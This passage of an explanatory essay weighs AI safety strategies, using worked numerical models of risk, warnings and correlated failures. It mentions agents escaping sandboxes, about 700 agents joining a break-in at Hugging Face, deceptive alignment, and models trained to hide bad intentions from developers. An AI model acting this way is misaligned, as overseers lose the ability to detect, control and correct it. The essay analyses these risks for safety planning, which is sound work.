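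How much people can adapt to a new AI ability depends on how long it takes to become widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan put this at a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the most capable closed ones, and they conclude that resilience should be the priority. But even a few months can be valuable if people make repairs quickly. If programmers repaired 500 a month of the roughly 6,000 serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, and attackers got an equally good tool after four months, about 4,000 flaws would still be open. At 1,500 repairs a month, the programmers would finish in time. Restricting access therefore gives people time to adapt, and it is more useful the faster they do so.

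Past experience gives some reason for optimism. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best and could fix the flaws they found. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

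Governments may also fail to build the resilience that this strategy requires. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's efforts underwhelming, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This seriously weakens their case, because a government that rejects limits on AI and then neglects resilience is waiting without being ready to respond.

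### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that preventing small failures could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. She would be better off falling now and breaking a few bones than falling later and dying, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

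They apply this reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first such failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

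If all four are true, people should not provide AI safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't apply it to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous.

Some AI safeguards do resemble the chalk. For example, cautious safeguards let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly. The third premise is therefore plausible for safeguards whose main effect is to let development continue.

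### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect failure. Every safeguard depends on people and equipment that can fail. Safety must also be almost perfect to prevent a catastrophe, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety keeps pace with AI's power on average, it may fall behind long enough to allow a disaster.

Even a small yearly risk makes failure almost certain in the end, unless people keep reducing the risk quickly enough. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century. If the risk instead starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%.

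Even reducing the risk every year may not be enough if the possible damage keeps growing. If the damage doubles each year while the risk halves, the expected loss stays about the same. For the expected loss to fall, developers would have to reduce the risk faster than the damage grows. This would be hard, and nobody has shown that they can do it, but that doesn't mean they are certain to fail.

### Is a later failure worse?

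Suppose that, without a safeguard, the first failure comes in year 2. With it, the failure comes in year 6 or never. Whether the safeguard reduces the expected damage depends on how fast the damage grows:

| How the damage grows | Damage in year 2 | Damage in year 6 | Chance of avoiding failure altogether at which the safeguard breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 4 | 64 | 94% |
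| Grows by one unit a year | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| Doubles every year up to a limit of 5 | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| Stays the same | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The argument is strong only in the first row or two. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum level of damage would limit the argument, but they doubt that there is a maximum for AI, since AI might do something even worse than killing everyone. People can also use the extra four years to improve their response. If a better response cut the damage in year 6 from 64 units to 3, the safeguard would be worthwhile even if it were certain to fail.

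The argument also compares only the first failures. A climber who breaks her ankle goes home, but AI developers usually carry on, as OpenAI did after its September pause. Suppose that, without the safeguard, failures happened in years 2, 4 and 6, and the damage from a failure doubled every year. The total would be 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 units, compared with 64 for the single failure in year 6 with the safeguard. An early failure helps only if it stops AI development or teaches people to make it safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb. But AI development doesn't start over after a failure, so later failures could be just as large as if the early one had never happened.

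Some measures both prevent a failure and reduce the harm if it happens. Handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. Many AI safeguards work the same way. Running an agent on a separate network makes it harder for the agent to escape and limits what it can reach if it does.

The argument for waiting is strongest against safeguards that remove small, visible failures but leave large ones possible. Training that taught a model to stop writing down its bad intentions without changing them would be worse than no safeguard, because developers would see fewer problems and might trust the model with more.

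### When no warning comes, or nobody acts on it

Waiting depends on warning failures, small failures that reveal a larger danger in time to prevent it. These may not come, for example if an AI system behaves well under test and does harm once it has enough power, which researchers call "deceptive alignment". Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI. The AI Futures Project expects such methods to work on early systems but not on much more capable ones.

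Even when warnings are common, a catastrophe may happen before people have had enough of them. Suppose that warnings and catastrophes happen independently and at random, with *r* warnings for each catastrophe on average. The chance of getting *k* warnings before the first catastrophe is:

(*r* ÷ (*r* + 1))ᵏ

| Average number of warnings per catastrophe | If people act after one warning | After three | After five |
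|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

If there are ten warnings for every catastrophe, people who act on the first warning have a 91% chance of acting in time, but people who need five warnings before they act have only a 62% chance. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. The incidents of 2026 show that some kinds of dangerous behaviour give warnings, but they don't show that all kinds do.

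People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers have mostly seen the 2026 incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security specialists have mostly seen companies that neglected basic precautions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects even to the word "rogue", saying it obscures important issues by treating software like a person. A developer that accepts only the security explanation might build a better sandbox without changing the model's behavior, while one that accepts only the alignment explanation might retrain the model without securing the sandbox. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably draw on both explanations.

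People may also ignore a warning, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the agents continue after an alert in June. The AI Futures Project gives the example of early March 2020, when some people dismissed COVID-19 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread as fast elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. By the time they had proof, it was too late for the cheapest measures. But acting on every alarm would also be a mistake. The AI Futures Project mentions that people panicked in 1910 over Halley's Comet, which did no harm.

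Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries to explain why some failures lead to change. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell which company is responsible. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, because researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies' algorithms cause. An AI failure is therefore more likely to lead to change if investigators can trace it to its source and a regulator or customer can punish the company. Kapoor and Narayanan say the reaction to the 2026 incidents has been fierce, but they leave open whether companies will change.

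### Conditions that favour waiting

Waiting makes most sense when failures are small, visible, reversible and independent of one another, and when someone can act on the lesson. Three cases differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions:

| Condition | An agent pays a forged invoice | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Someone uses an open-weight model to design a pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|---|
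| Small | Yes | Fairly small, though it affected several companies | No |
| Visible | Usually, when the accounts don't match | Yes to the victim, but OpenAI took over a week to find out | Possibly only after people fall ill |
| Reversible | Often, if the bank can recover the money | Partly: the victim could replace passwords but not recall copied code | No |
| Independent | Usually | No, about 700 agents joined in | No, each infection causes others |
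| Someone can act on the lesson | Yes, the company can change its checks | Yes, OpenAI controlled the agents | Only partly, since nobody can recall the weights |

Whether failures are independent is easy to overlook, because it doesn't change the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the other 990 can learn from them. If all 1,000 use the same model and share the same hidden fault, there may be a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that they all fail on the same day. The average is still ten failures a year, but the companies would probably go years without a failure and then all fail before any could learn from the others.
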